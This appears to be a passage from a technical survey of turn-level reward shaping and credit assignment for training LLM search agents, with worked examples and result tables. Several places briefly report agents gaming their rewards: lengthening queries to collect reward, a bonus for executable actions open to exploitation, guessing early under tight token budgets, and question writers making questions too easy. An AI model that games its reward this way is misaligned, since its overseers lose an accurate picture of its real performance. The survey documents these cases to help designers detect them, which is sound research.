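| 1 (finds the director) | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 4.7 |
| 2 (repeats the search) | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.12 | 0.0 |
| 3 (finds the year) | 4.6 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 4.6 |

If each turn provides information used only by the next turn, credit through links equals the undiscounted return-to-go. In the four-fact example with a 1 per cent chance of guessing the answer, the facts would receive 4.60, 4.59, 4.38 and 2.82. The methods differ when the agent never uses what some turns contribute, because only the return-to-go credits those turns.

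*Harness-G* also compares each lookup with up to four other actions the agent could have taken at the same point. The program previews what those actions would have found, scores each result and subtracts the average gain from the lookup's credit. In the rollout about *The Metamorphosis of Mr. Samsa*, this lowers the credit for looking up Caroline Leaf from 0.61 to 0.59. The earlier choice to keep the sentence naming her receives 0.61 through the link.

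The two credits add up to 1.20, about twice the gain that produced them. A long chain can multiply a gain further, since every turn may receive the full amount. The guarantee of policy invariance therefore does not apply.

A link also shows only that the agent used some information, which it may not have needed. If two turns supply information for a lookup, each gets half the credit, even if one provided the essential name and the other a minor detail. As with the return-to-go, this method passes no credit back if no later turn gains anything.

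*Harness-G* credits the latest turn that produced an item. This rarely causes trouble because its menu removes duplicates. If the method were adapted to ordinary web search, though, a repeated search might return the director's name again, and the program would then credit that search instead of the bridge step. Crediting the first turn that found the name would avoid this.

### Results and dependence on the menu

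Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for 120 updates, with eight rollouts per question and at most six turns. The table shows F1 scores on three multi-hop datasets for agents that all used the menu.

| Turn rewards | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.45 | 61.32 | 43.58 |
| IGPO | 63.58 | 62.74 | 44.71 |
| *Harness-G*, both kinds of credit | 65.53 | 65.87 | 46.46 |

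The full method scores 1.8 to 3.1 points higher than IGPO and 2.9 to 4.6 points higher than training without turn rewards. Removing either kind of credit lowered the scores on all three datasets. On HotpotQA, exact match fell from 59.38 per cent to 53.50 without credit through links, to 57.36 without the comparison to alternatives, and to 54.21 without either. Rewarding only the immediate comparison did slightly worse than having no turn rewards, as one would expect if it gave too little credit to early steps.

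These differences come from only 128 test questions per dataset, so 3 points is about four questions. Exact-match scores can therefore change only in steps of 0.78 points. The full method's scores fit these steps, but 53.50, 57.36 and 54.21 do not. These three scores may be averages over several runs or come from a different set of questions, which would make the comparison less direct.

The menu seems to matter much more than the reward. Without turn rewards, agents with the menu scored 17 to 36 points higher in F1 than agents that wrote free-text queries. Hou and colleagues describe this as a matched comparison, but the free-text scores are identical to published figures that they elsewhere attribute to a different software setup, so the menu's true effect is uncertain.

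The comparison with alternatives depends on the menu because the program needs a short list of possible actions and a way to preview their results. An agent that can write any query has no such list. The links between turns require less, since a program could look for names in a new query that first appeared in an earlier result. It would miss paraphrases, though, and could mistake a coincidental match for use of that result. Hou and colleagues tested their credit method only with the menu, so their results provide no direct evidence for this simpler version.

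### Tracking web pages across rollouts

Pang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ICA*, keep records that do not require a menu. Their agents search the web and fetch pages, and the program identifies search results and pages by their web addresses. For each address, it compares the success rates of different rollouts of the same question:

utility = success rate with the page − success rate without it

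The program ranks the addresses by utility and selects a top fraction, excluding any whose utility is not positive. A search or fetch turn gets a reward of 1 if it brought in at least one selected address, and 0 otherwise. This method needs no scorer, because the only information it uses about the answer is whether each rollout succeeded.

Under this rule, a bridge step can earn as much reward as the final discovery. If only successful rollouts find the page naming the director, that page's address has high utility, even though the page does not contain the year of birth. But a repeated search that returns the same address also gets a reward of 1, because the reward depends only on what each turn returned.

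A page can also get a high score by coincidence. If one rollout succeeds and seven fail, every page found only in the successful one has a utility of 1, even if the agent didn't need it. More rollouts would make this less common. When all rollouts succeed or all fail, the tool turns get an advantage of zero, so the method gives no partial credit on questions where every rollout fails.

### Comparing turns at the same position

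Chen and colleagues' A²TGPO keeps both the gold-answer potential and the return-to-go, but normalises a question's gains separately for first turns, second turns and so on, whereas IGPO normalises the gains from all turns together. For each turn, A²TGPO then adds up the normalised gains from that turn to the end, divides by the square root of the number of search turns in the sum, and adds the normalised outcome reward. Dividing by the square root corrects for the larger number of terms in the sums for early turns.

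For the film-director example and its failed partner, turn 1 has gains of 0.1 and 0, which become +1 and −1. Turn 2 has two equal gains, so neither rollout gets credit there. Turn 3 has gains of 4.6 and 0, which also become +1 and −1. The advantages in the successful rollout are then:

| Turn | IGPO | A²TGPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (finds the director) | +2.38 | 1 + 2/√3 = +2.15 |
| 2 (repeats the search) | +2.78 | 1 + 1/√2 = +1.71 |
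| 3 (finds the year) | +3.24 | 1 + 1 = +2.00 |
| 4 (answers) | +1.00 | +1.00 |

The bridge step now has the highest advantage. Its small gain counts as much as the gain from the final discovery because the program compares it only with another first search, which gained nothing.

This is also why the result is fragile. If the scorer mistakenly gives the partner's first search a gain of 0.2, the normalised gains for turn 1 swap, and the bridge step's advantage drops to +1.00, below that of the repeated search. A turn's position is only a rough guide to what an agent is doing. If one agent finds the director in turn 1 and another in turn 2, the method compares a bridge step with whatever the other agent did first. If only one rollout reaches a certain turn, A²TGPO sets that turn's normalised gain to zero.

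A²TGPO also changes how far one update can move the policy. It widens the clipping range for turns with high normalised gains and narrows it for turns with low ones, by up to 30 per cent in either direction. This adjustment uses only a turn's own gain, so it can limit learning from a bridge step even when later gains have given that step a high advantage.

Chen and colleagues started from IGPO with Qwen3-4B and added the changes one at a time. After the 1.4-point gain from normalising by position, the square-root correction raised average exact match on the multi-hop sets from 46.27 to 46.71 per cent. Adaptive clipping then raised it to 48.06, 2.0 points above GRPO. A²TGPO also beat GRPO by 2.1 points with Qwen3-8B and by 2.6 with Qwen2.5-7B. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they may be somewhat higher for all the methods than scores at a fixed stopping point.

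### Separating what earns credit from who receives it

These methods often change both how they measure progress and how they use that measure in training, so their results rarely show which change helped. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*. They built 14,000 training questions from Wikipedia and recorded each question's subquestions and the passages needed to answer them. They then trained Qwen3-4B with five rollouts per question and compared three measures of progress.

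Evidence coverage is the share of subquestions for which the agent has found the required passages. Coverage with prerequisites counts a subquestion only when the agent has also found the required passages for the subquestions it depends on. Answer match checks whether a retrieved document contains the final answer. With all three measures, a search earns credit only for raising the best score so far, so finding the same evidence again earns nothing.

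One of their questions is which dynasty the father of Burma's king from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. A search found passages identifying the king and the father's dynasty, but not the passage showing that the two men were father and son. Coverage was two-thirds, but coverage with prerequisites was one-third because the dynasty did not count without the family link. A later search that found the link would earn one-third under coverage and two-thirds under coverage with prerequisites.

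Huang and colleagues used each measure in two ways. In the first, they added the rollout's total progress to its outcome reward, so every token shared the benefit. In the second, they compared the progress of each search with that of other rollouts at the same step and added the result only to that search's query tokens. The table gives the average F1 over seven question sets. Training on the outcome reward alone scored 51.25.

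| Measure of progress | Credit to the whole rollout | Credit to the individual search |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | 52.82 | 52.96 |

Crediting the individual search worked better for both measures, by 1.7 points for one and 0.1 for the other. Requiring prerequisites helped slightly when the whole rollout shared the credit but hurt when individual searches received it. Huang and colleagues conclude that designers should choose the measure and the recipient of the credit together. However, they did not match the overall strength of the two kinds of update, which may explain part of the difference.

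Answer match, with credit to individual searches, scored 53.51, only 0.8 points below coverage on average. Answer match gives a bridge step no credit unless the answer appears in its results, whereas coverage rewards the step as soon as the agent finds the evidence. Coverage scored 3.6 points higher on 2WikiMultihopQA and 1.6 higher on MuSiQue, but 0.2 lower on HotpotQA. Direct credit for intermediate evidence seems to help on some multi-hop questions, but much of the overall gain does not depend on it.

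Huang and colleagues also tested whether it matters which search gets the credit. They shuffled the credits among rollouts of the same question at the same search step, which kept the amounts the same but often gave them to the wrong search. Average F1 fell by 2.1 points for coverage credit and 3.1 for answer-match credit. Misplaced turn rewards can be worse than none, since training with shuffled answer-match credit did worse than training on the outcome alone.

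They also tested whether turn rewards mainly help when every rollout on a question gets the same outcome reward. Restricting coverage credit to those questions lowered performance by 2.27 points, while removing it from only those questions lowered performance by 0.32. Most of the benefit therefore came from questions where GRPO already had some signal. The comparison is not exact because both restrictions reduce the total credit, but it suggests that providing a signal when outcomes are tied is only a small part of what turn rewards can do.

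On 1,200 separate questions, coverage credit for individual searches raised the average share of evidence found from 27.5 to 32.0 per cent. The number of searches per question barely changed, from 2.45 to 2.55. Agents from the two training methods gave about equally good answers when they had found the same share of the evidence. The credit seems to have taught the agent to search better, but there is little sign that the agent made better use of what it found.

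## Changing what the potential measures

The potential still measures the chance of answering correctly now if a method passes gains back to earlier turns or changes the scale, as TRACE does with its log-ratio. A designer can instead choose a potential that rises at the bridge step.

### The chance of eventual success

Let V(s) be the probability that the current policy answers correctly when it continues from transcript s. With V as the potential and γ = 1, the reward for each search is the change in V. In the film-director example, V starts at 0.5.

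| Turn | V after the turn | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (finds the director) | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| 2 (repeats the search) | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 3 (finds the year) | 1.0 | +0.2 |

The bridge step now earns 60 per cent of the total reward, compared with 2 per cent when the potential was the gold answer's log-probability. If the agent had few searches left, the repeated search would lower V and earn a negative reward.

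These are also the right amounts for training. After action a in transcript s, the average of V over possible next transcripts is Q(s, a), the expected outcome of taking that action. A search therefore earns, on average,

Q(s, a) − V(s)

which is the advantage of that action. The trainer doesn't need to add later rewards to it. The changes also average zero over the policy's own choices, so subtracting a group's mean gain, as IGPO does, would no longer hold back early turns in a systematic way.

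Training on the outcome alone gives the bridge step the same average credit, but with much more noise. With a perfect critic, the step gets an advantage of +0.5 in the 80 per cent of rollouts that go on to succeed and −0.5 in the rest, for a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With V as the potential, the step gets 0.3 every time, whatever the agent does later. Exact shaping can reduce noise in this way, which fits the modest gain per update that Singh and colleagues found with an estimate of V.

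V also depends on what the agent can do. If an agent can't use the director's name, finding it doesn't raise V. If an agent fails every time, V is zero everywhere and no step earns any reward. So the ideal potential gives no partial credit on the hardest questions, where many designers most want it.

Nobody can read V off a transcript, so designers use substitutes.

| What the reward measures | What it requires | Credit for the bridge step in the example |
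|---|---|---|
| Success rate of continuations from each step | Many extra partial rollouts | 60 per cent of the total, but noisy |
| A learned share of the final reward | A model trained on earlier rollouts | Depends on how the model splits the reward |
| Effect of real documents compared with random ones | A gold answer and extra scoring | None, if the method ignores small gains |
| Effect of the feedback on the agent's next action | Extra scoring but no gold answer | Large only if the agent uses the fact at once |
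| Progress along a known solution | A reference solution and a way to check against it | Half, if the director and the year each count as one point |

### Running the agent onward from each step

To train a reward model for search agents, Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *PRInTS*, estimated V from continuations, as Singh and colleagues did. They had Qwen3-32B run eight continuations from each step to a final answer. If mₜ is the share of correct answers after step t, the step's score is

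gₜ = (mₜ − mₜ₋₁) × 8/2

which lies between −4 and 4.

One of their questions asks in which city the director of a documentary about Frank Zappa took part in an event in July 1965. The agent had identified the director but doubted he could have been there because of his age. One possible next step was to look up his date of birth. This search could not reveal the city, but it raised the success rate from 0.50 to 0.875, for a score of 1.5. Another was to assume the question was wrong and search for a film premiere, which lowered the success rate to zero, for a score of −2. Neither search is likely to have changed the probability of the gold answer much.

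The drawback is sampling error. With M continuations and a true success rate p, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/M)

or about 0.18 for M = 8 and p = 0.5. A gain is the difference between two such estimates, so its error is larger. For the bridge step in the film-director example, with true rates of 0.5 and 0.8, the gain is 0.3 and its standard error is 0.23. In about 15 per cent of cases, eight continuations from each point would show no gain or even a loss. Halving the error would take four times as many continuations.

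Lee and colleagues measured the noise on 400 questions, using 32 continuations per step as the reference. The average error in the estimated success rate was 0.097 with 4 continuations and 0.037 with 16. The noise ranked the worse step above the better one in 3.6 per cent of pairs with 4 continuations and 1.8 per cent with 16. These figures somewhat understate the noise, because the smaller samples came from the same 32 continuations as the reference. The steps in each pair were also unusually easy to tell apart, since one came from a successful continuation and the other was a random alternative.

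A 4-billion-parameter model trained to predict the scores avoids the need to run continuations every time. It also keeps a running summary of the search, because long transcripts made its judgements worse. When an agent proposes four next steps, the model picks the one with the highest predicted score. This raised Qwen3-32B's average accuracy on three sets of web-research questions from 29.5 to 38.8 per cent. Using a model trained on the same continuations but with only good-or-bad labels raised accuracy by 1.5 points. The size of the change in V therefore seems to contain useful information, although the summaries may account for part of the difference.

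They used the model only to choose steps at test time and left reinforcement learning to future work. With 16 candidates instead of 8, accuracy fell, because the model increasingly scored steps that looked informative above steps that gave the answer, and the agent ran out of turns. A policy trained on these scores could learn to favor the same steps. The scores also come from Qwen3-32B's continuations, so they become outdated as soon as the trained agent's abilities differ from that model's.

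### Learning each step's share of the outcome

A cheaper approach learns from rollouts that the trainer already has. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, train a model to give every step a contribution, with the contributions in a rollout adding up to its final reward. If ĉₜ is the contribution of step t and R is the final reward, training minimises

(Σₜ ĉₜ − R)²

over ten rollouts of each training task. The contributions then replace the final reward in PPO.

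This objective doesn't determine how to divide the reward among the steps. Suppose the model assigns 1 to the action that completes a task and 0 to everything else. The sum is right for every rollout, so the error is zero, but the bridge step gets no credit. Contributions equal to the changes in V can fit just as well if the first step also includes the starting value. The split depends on which solution the model learns. A designer could remove this ambiguity by training the running total after every step to predict R. The best prediction under squared error is then V.

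SPA-RL's estimator is a small network, but its input is the internal state of a 3-billion-parameter language model, which has to process the whole transcript and needs its own training. The added computation is therefore closer to that of a separate scorer. Zhang's survey of credit assignment describes it as negligible because the estimator is small, but that leaves out the language model, which accounts for most of the computation.

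SPA-RL succeeded on 79.1 per cent of unseen ALFWorld household tasks, compared with 73.9 per cent for PPO and 75.4 per cent for the best alternatives. Its relative improvement over PPO reached 25 per cent on tasks that took 25 to 29 steps, but it did worse than PPO on tasks of fewer than 5 steps. One would expect this pattern if early steps had received better credit. However, the test set has only 134 tasks, so SPA-RL succeeded on just five more than the best alternatives, and each group of tasks of similar length is small.

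The reward also includes 0.5 for every action the environment can execute, useful or not. Without a discount, an agent that completes a task in 8 steps earns about 1 + 4 = 5, while one that fails after 20 executable actions earns about 10. Wang, Leong and colleagues argue that their learned contributions leave the training objective unchanged, but their argument doesn't cover this bonus. Their agents started from expert demonstrations and trained for only one pass, which may have been too short for them to exploit the bonus. Removing either the bonus or the learned contributions lowered success to 77.6 per cent, a difference of two tasks.

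*T2SPO* (2026) estimates the progress of new steps with TabPFN, a ready-made model for predicting values in tables, instead of training an estimator. It stores past successful rollouts and gives them to TabPFN as examples. The stored examples change during training, but the model stays frozen. The method achieved higher success rates than those published for GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. It can't help an agent that has no successful rollouts.

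### Comparing a turn with its absence

Another group of rewards asks what difference the search results made. *IG-Search* compares the gold answer's average log-probability given the real documents with its average given random ones:

IGₜ = log π(gold answer | real documents at step t) − mean of log π(gold answer | random documents at step t)

The random documents come from other questions in the same batch, and everything before the results stays the same. Using an empty page instead is simpler but performed worst, and it also changes the transcript's length and structure. Since both transcripts contain the agent's earlier reasoning, a correct guess written before the search no longer creates a gain by itself. A correct guess can still create a gain if the agent writes it in the short summary that follows each search, because the method replaces that summary along with the documents.

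The method then sets any raw gain between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero, because small values often occur when the model already knows the answer. It reduces negative gains to a tenth of their size, since full penalties could teach the agent to stop searching. Gains above 3 grow only logarithmically. The resulting reward raises or lowers the probability of only the query's tokens. The method divides this reward by the query's length, because agents otherwise learned to write long queries to collect more reward.

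The rule for small gains removes the bridge step's reward. If random pages leave the potential at −5.0, finding the director gains 0.1, which the method sets to zero. Even if random pages distracted the model and lowered the potential to −5.3, the gain of 0.4 would also be set to zero. Finding the year gains 4.6, which the method reduces to 3.96. The method doesn't pass later gains back to earlier queries either, so the bridge step gets credit only from the outcome of the whole rollout.

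*IG-Search* nevertheless averaged 43.0 per cent exact match with Qwen2.5-3B on the seven question sets, 0.9 points above GiGPO and 1.6 points above the best method that rewards only whole rollouts. Better credit for bridge steps is unlikely to explain this gain, because the reward does not measure how well a query prepares the next search. The comparison with random documents only makes it a cleaner measure of how well the query finds the answer.

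*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures whether the feedback changed what the agent did next. The method is for agents that have to ask users for missing details, such as flight dates. It computes the average log-probability of the agent's actual next action twice, once with the feedback and once with "No information found." in its place. The difference is the reward for the turn that brought the feedback.

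This can give a bridge step a large reward. Suppose the agent's next action is an eight-token search query, and three of the tokens are the director's name. Each of those three has a probability of 0.8 with the search results and 0.001 without them. If the other tokens' probabilities don't change, the reward is 3 × log(800)/8, or about 2.5, even though the gold answer is hardly more likely than before.

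In the example rollout, though, the agent repeats its search before it uses the director's name. The feedback from turn 1 barely affects that repeated query, so the bridge step earns almost nothing unless the agent's reasoning mentions the director. Turn 2 doesn't earn the reward either. The name in its results is already in the transcript from turn 1, so hiding those results barely affects the next query. The credit for finding the director is lost because the method measures only how feedback affects the next action.

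The reward also measures how much the feedback influences the next action, not how useful it is. A page that names the wrong director gets the same reward if the agent then searches for that person. Kong and colleagues prove that the average reward equals the mutual information between the feedback and the next action, which measures how strongly the two depend on each other. This requires the comparison without feedback to average over all the feedback the agent might have received. A fixed placeholder only approximates that average, and the rewards will be too high if the agent reacts oddly to the placeholder.

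They also prove that an agent needs a minimum amount of information to succeed. If a user has one of eight equally likely goals in mind, an agent that identifies the goal 90 per cent of the time must have a total information gain of at least 1.56 nats. An agent can reach that total without identifying the goal, because the information may be irrelevant.

To keep training focused on the task, InfoPO gives information gain the most weight when all rollouts in a group have the same outcome, and less as their outcomes differ more. It beat GRPO-based methods by 14 to 16 per cent on tests of interactive agents. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this weighting may have a drawback, since most of the benefit from their turn rewards came from questions with mixed outcomes.

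### Measuring progress along a known solution

If the trainer has a complete solution, it can reward each part that the agent reaches. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) break a reference solution into reasoning points, such as intermediate results in a proof. The potential is the number of points the agent has reached, and the reward for each segment of its work is the increase in potential. In the film-director question, if the two points are the director's name and the birth year, the bridge step and the final discovery earn 1 each and the repeated search earns 0.

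An agent may find a better route than the reference. The method therefore counts a point as reached once the agent has reached everything that depends on it, so a correct final answer counts as reaching every point. Otherwise, an agent that followed the reference most of the way and failed could score higher than one that succeeded by another route.

Fu and colleagues let failed attempts keep their points because they want to train on problems that the agent never solves. They prove that the best policies are the same as under the outcome reward if some policy can always succeed. If none can, the best policies may differ. Suppose a problem has ten points. Plan A succeeds half the time and otherwise earns no points, for an average of 5. Plan B succeeds 40 per cent of the time and otherwise earns eight points, for an average of 8.8. Training would favour plan B, although it succeeds less often.

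Counting points can also reward early steps more than the ideal potential would. Suppose a problem has 20 steps in a fixed order and the agent completes each with a probability of 0.8. The first step raises the chance of eventual success from 1.2 to 1.4 per cent, and the last raises it from 80 to 100 per cent. A point count gives both steps the same reward, and so would the logarithm of V.

This is useful in long tasks because it keeps the training signal from disappearing. In Fu and colleagues' analysis, the agent reaches each point with probability p once it has the prerequisites. With outcome rewards alone, the signal-to-noise ratio of an update shrinks in proportion to pⁿᐟ² for n points. If p is 0.8, going from 10 points to 40 makes the ratio 28 times smaller. With rewards for each segment, the ratio falls no faster than 1/log n under their assumptions, and in some tasks it improves with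 length.

The experiment used GSM-Infinite, a set of synthetic mathematics problems of adjustable length. The model trained was Qwen3-1.7B, and a Gemini model judged which points each quarter of a solution had reached.

| Reward | Success, length 8 | Success, length 16 | Success, length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Likelihood of the reference answer | 82.8% | 12.6% | 9.8% |
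| Points, credited to the whole rollout | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, credited to each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

The likelihood reward did best on short problems but barely beat GRPO on the longest ones, where segment-level points doubled the success rate. We would expect this pattern if the answer's likelihood gives too little credit to early progress. But the likelihood method here scores whole solutions instead of turns, and none of these agents used search, so the result is only indirect evidence about information-gain rewards.

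The judge also needs checking. Fu and colleagues gave the policy longer and longer portions of the reference solution and compared its success rate with the judge's scores. The rank correlation was 0.86 with a prompt chosen for this purpose, compared with 0.77 for an ordinary grading prompt. A designer can therefore run continuations on a small sample to choose a potential that takes little compute, and then use that potential in training.

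The results were more mixed on real mathematics problems. The method gave the highest success rate on a set of problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it scored 53.5 per cent, compared with 56.0 per cent for GRPO. Agents trained on the hardest set with 4,000 tokens per attempt did better than those trained with 8,000 when both were allowed 16,000 at test time. With 8,000 tokens, the agents could only just reach a correct answer, and they learned to guess early.

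*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that work on files with a command line. For each task, a program creates a complete, correct set of data and the correct result of every stage, then corrupts the files that the agent will receive. After each turn, the program compares the agent's files with the correct ones. The potential Φ is a weighted average of the stages' scores, between 0 and 1, and a stage's score can't exceed that of any stage it depends on. Writing a plausible final report before repairing the data therefore earns little, while repairing an early file earns its full weight immediately.

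The total reward for a rollout is

1 if it passes + 0.25 × final Φ

Like Fu and colleagues, Hu and colleagues keep the final potential on purpose, and they write that this "deliberately changes the objective". They do so because agents fail so often at first. If an agent passes 5 per cent of the time, all eight rollouts fail in 66 per cent of groups, and if it passes 1 per cent of the time, they all fail in 92 per cent. Untrained Qwen3.8-27B passed about 3 per cent of Hu and colleagues' tasks, so without partial credit most groups would have given no training signal.

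The small weight limits the harm. In the example with plans A and B, plan A now earns an average of 0.625 and plan B 0.62, so training narrowly favours the plan that succeeds more often. Since a passing rollout always has Φ = 1, training on this reward can lower the pass rate by at most 0.25 × (1 − R*), where R* is the best achievable pass rate. If the best policy passes half the tasks, the loss is at most 12.5 percentage points. This is a reasonable answer to the dispute over exact invariance, because the designer knows what the added term rewards and how much it can lower the pass rate.

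Training raised Qwen3.8-27B's pass rate from 4 to 10 per cent on 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and from 76.4 to 79.4 per cent on the easier Terminal-Bench 2.1. To separate the effect of the reward from that of the new tasks, Hu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the same tasks with different rewards. Its average score on 18 computing and mathematics tasks was 0.29 with progress rewards and 0.25 with the outcome alone, which was also its score before training. Rewarding the level of Φ at every turn instead of its change also scored 0.29, but agents more often ran out of space before submitting. The test is too small to show which of these two versions is better. The case for giving partial credit at all is stronger, partly because a training step took 9.0 GPU-hours with progress rewards and 16.7 without.

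These rewards credit early correct steps because someone has already worked out what those steps are. In *TEV*, producing a new task takes about 30 seconds of processor time and no model calls, but people and coding agents first have to write and check a generator for each kind of task. Ordinary search questions come with only an answer. Huang and colleagues' lists of required passages are the nearest equivalent, but an agent that found the answer through other pages would get no credit from the lists.

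### When there is no gold answer

Many tasks have neither a reference solution nor a gold answer. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* builds a substitute target from the agent's own answers. The agent attempts a question several times, and a separate language model groups the final answers that mean the same thing. Each group gets a weight that depends on how many rollouts reached it and how well the retrieved documents support it:

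weight of a group ∝ share of rollouts × exp(η × evidence support)

where η sets the influence of the evidence. Suppose five of eight rollouts answer 1956 and three answer 1946, with support of 0.2 and 0.8. With η = 1, the weights are 0.48 and 0.52, so the better-supported minority answer moves ahead.

The method then rewards each turn for making the rollout's own eventual answer more likely. If q is the weight of that answer's group, the reward is

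q × (log-probability of the group after the turn − log-probability before it)

and the final turn also earns an amount proportional to q. If one group has all the weight and contains only the gold answer, this becomes the usual information-gain reward. It therefore has the same weakness with bridge steps, because finding the director makes neither 1946 nor 1956 much more likely.

It also rewards progress toward wrong answers. In the example, a turn that leads toward 1956 earns 92 per cent as much as an equally convincing turn toward 1946. Surprising answers also earn more. If two answers have equal weight and both end at 90 per cent probability, one that started at 0.1 per cent gains three times as much as one that started at 10 per cent. The paper calls the reward potential-based, but the potential depends on the answer the agent later gives. Two rollouts of the same question can therefore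 start from different values, so the guarantee does not apply.

The table shows average exact match over the seven question sets.

| Training method | Uses gold answers | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| IGPO | Yes | 36.9% | 40.1% |
| TTRL, rewards only the most common answer | No | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| EMPO, rewards answers by how common they are | No | 35.3% | 37.7% |
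| *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* | No | 36.0% | 38.8% |

The method uses no gold answers, yet it comes within about a point of IGPO and, with the larger model, matches GRPO. With the smaller model, the average fell to 34.6 per cent without the turn rewards and to 34.7 without the evidence weighting. The gain over EMPO on multi-hop questions is uneven. It was 6.6 and 5.5 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, the only multi-hop set that supplied training questions. On the other three, the method was sometimes ahead and sometimes behind, by up to 4.8 points.

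## Checking a training run for misleading rewards

Even a well-chosen potential will give some turns misleading rewards. This rarely shows in the average reward, which can rise steadily while some good searches lose reward and some pointless ones gain it. The known cases come almost entirely from question answering, and most leave signs a designer can look for in a run's logs.

### Good searches with negative rewards

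One HotpotQA training question is "Who is the author of Childhood?", and its gold answer is Leo Tolstoy. The agent that Wang and colleagues were training searched for the book, found an autobiographical work of the same title by Nathalie Sarraute, and gave her name. The search had a gain of −0.81, and the answer had an F1 of zero. Both books fit the question, so the agent's answer was as good as the gold one.

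An outcome reward also penalises this answer, but IGPO penalises the search as well. Wang and colleagues often saw this pattern in the training set and consider it the main reason that IGPO sometimes does worse than GRPO. IGPO did worse on 3.6 per cent of test questions overall, ranging from 2.2 per cent on Natural Questions to 5.2 per cent on TriviaQA. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of these questions were ambiguous, and even two runs of the same method would differ on some questions, so the overall figure doesn't measure the harm that ambiguous questions do.

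Some searches are unhelpful and should get a negative gain, so a negative gain alone doesn't show that the reward is misleading. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), which measures information gain differently, describes a search for a magazine that returned a song and scored −0.915. Agreement between rollouts is a better sign that a question is ambiguous. If several rollouts reach the same answer, the documents support it, and the gold answer's probability falls in all of them, the gold answer may be only one of several valid answers. Training already records the answers and gains, so a designer can list these questions and read them.

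Adding Sarraute as an accepted answer helps only if the potential sums the answers' probabilities. If the potential averages their log-probabilities, as in *IG-Search*, a search that finds Sarraute can still lose reward because it makes Tolstoy less likely.

In the *Watchmen* rollout that Xie and colleagues print, a successful search received a slightly negative reward. Ambiguity doesn't explain this, but scoring noise may. Such small errors matter most when no rollout finds the answer.

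A designer can estimate this noise by scoring the same transcript several times with harmless changes, such as reordering the retrieved passages or rewording the stub sentence. If these changes move the potential by 0.2, the 0.1 reward for a bridge step in one rollout is not a reliable signal.

### Answers that need little or no evidence

If the scorer already gives the correct answer a high probability, a search can't raise it much, but normalisation can still turn tiny differences between gains into large advantages. *IG-Search* avoids this by setting small gains to zero, which also removes the reward for most bridge steps. An alternative is to drop questions whose potential starts high and whose gains vary no more than the noise.

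A question can also need less evidence than it appears to. Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Free*, address this problem for a model that writes training questions for a search agent. The program gives the question writer a chain of linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, with a passage for each item in the chain. It then computes

gain = answer's score with all passages − highest score under any shortcut

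where each score is the answer's average log-probability. The shortcuts are having no passages, having only the starting passage, having the results of a single search for the question, and having any one passage from the chain. The question earns a reward only if the gain is positive, and a smooth cap keeps this reward below 3.

For a question about Lake Ontario and the Saint Lawrence, the gain was +1.42 when the shortcuts left out the starting passage and −0.95 when they included it. For a question whose answer was the Macquarie River, the gain fell from +9.75 to −0.12 when the program also scored each passage alone. Without these additions, both would have been rewarded as multi-step questions, even though a single passage supported the answer.

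Such questions can be very common in generated training data. Qian and colleagues reproduced Dr. Zero, an earlier method that rewards the question writer according to how difficult the agent finds its questions. Their reproduction with Qwen2.5-3B produced 20,201 questions labelled as multi-hop, but the starting passage already contained the answer to 96.4 per cent of them. They also had GPT-4o try to answer 100 questions from each of three methods under the shortcut conditions. The table shows how often it gave the intended answer.

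| How the questions were written | No passages | Starting passage only | One search | Any single passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Zero | 17% | 81% | 65% | 88% |
| Fact chains with a difficulty reward | 48% | 20% | 45% | 51% |
| Dr. Free | 5% | 3% | 2% | 5% |

Agents trained on Dr. Free's questions averaged 37.5 per cent exact match at 3B and 40.1 per cent at 7B, compared with 32.6 and 37.2 per cent for Dr. Zero. Keeping the fact chains but rewarding difficulty lowered the 3B average to 34.3 per cent. Qian and colleagues repeated their own training three times at each size, and the worst run at each size beat Dr. Zero's published average by at least 2.8 points.

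This reward goes to the question writer, not to the agent's search turns, but a designer could use the same scores to filter an agent's training questions. The single-passage test may be too strict for this. In the film-director example, a biography that contains only one birth year makes that year easy to guess, so the question could fail the test even though the agent would need the director's name to find the biography. The single-search test better identifies questions that require several searches.

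Qian and colleagues also report a misleading training curve. They normally replace the scorer with the latest agent after each round of training. When they kept the original scorer for a second round, the agent's training reward was higher than with the updated scorer, but its reward on held-out questions fell from 0.363 to 0.243. With the updated scorer, it fell only from 0.378 to 0.373. They suggest that the question writer had learned to write questions that were too easy. A designer who looked only at the training reward would have preferred the worse run, so it is important to also track accuracy on a fixed set of held-out questions.

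### Long and open-ended answers

Tao and colleagues tested TRACE on questions with short answers. They doubt that the gold answer's log-probability would work as well for long or open-ended answers, such as a code change across several files or a reply to a request with no single best response.

Suppose a reference code change has 400 tokens, and only 10 of them depend on finding the bug. If finding it raises the probability of each of those 10 from 1 to 90 per cent, the average log-probability over all 400 rises by about 0.11. Opening an unrelated file in the same coding style might raise the probability of each of the other 390 from 80 to 90 per cent, which also adds about 0.11. The potential would then reward learning the project's style about as much as finding the bug. It could also penalise a correct fix that differs from the reference.

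A designer can check for this by breaking the gain down by answer token and seeing whether it comes from the tokens that matter. For code, Tao and colleagues suggest measuring progress by running the program instead. Hu and colleagues take a similar approach, computing rewards by comparing an agent's files with correct ones.

### Does information gain resist gaming?

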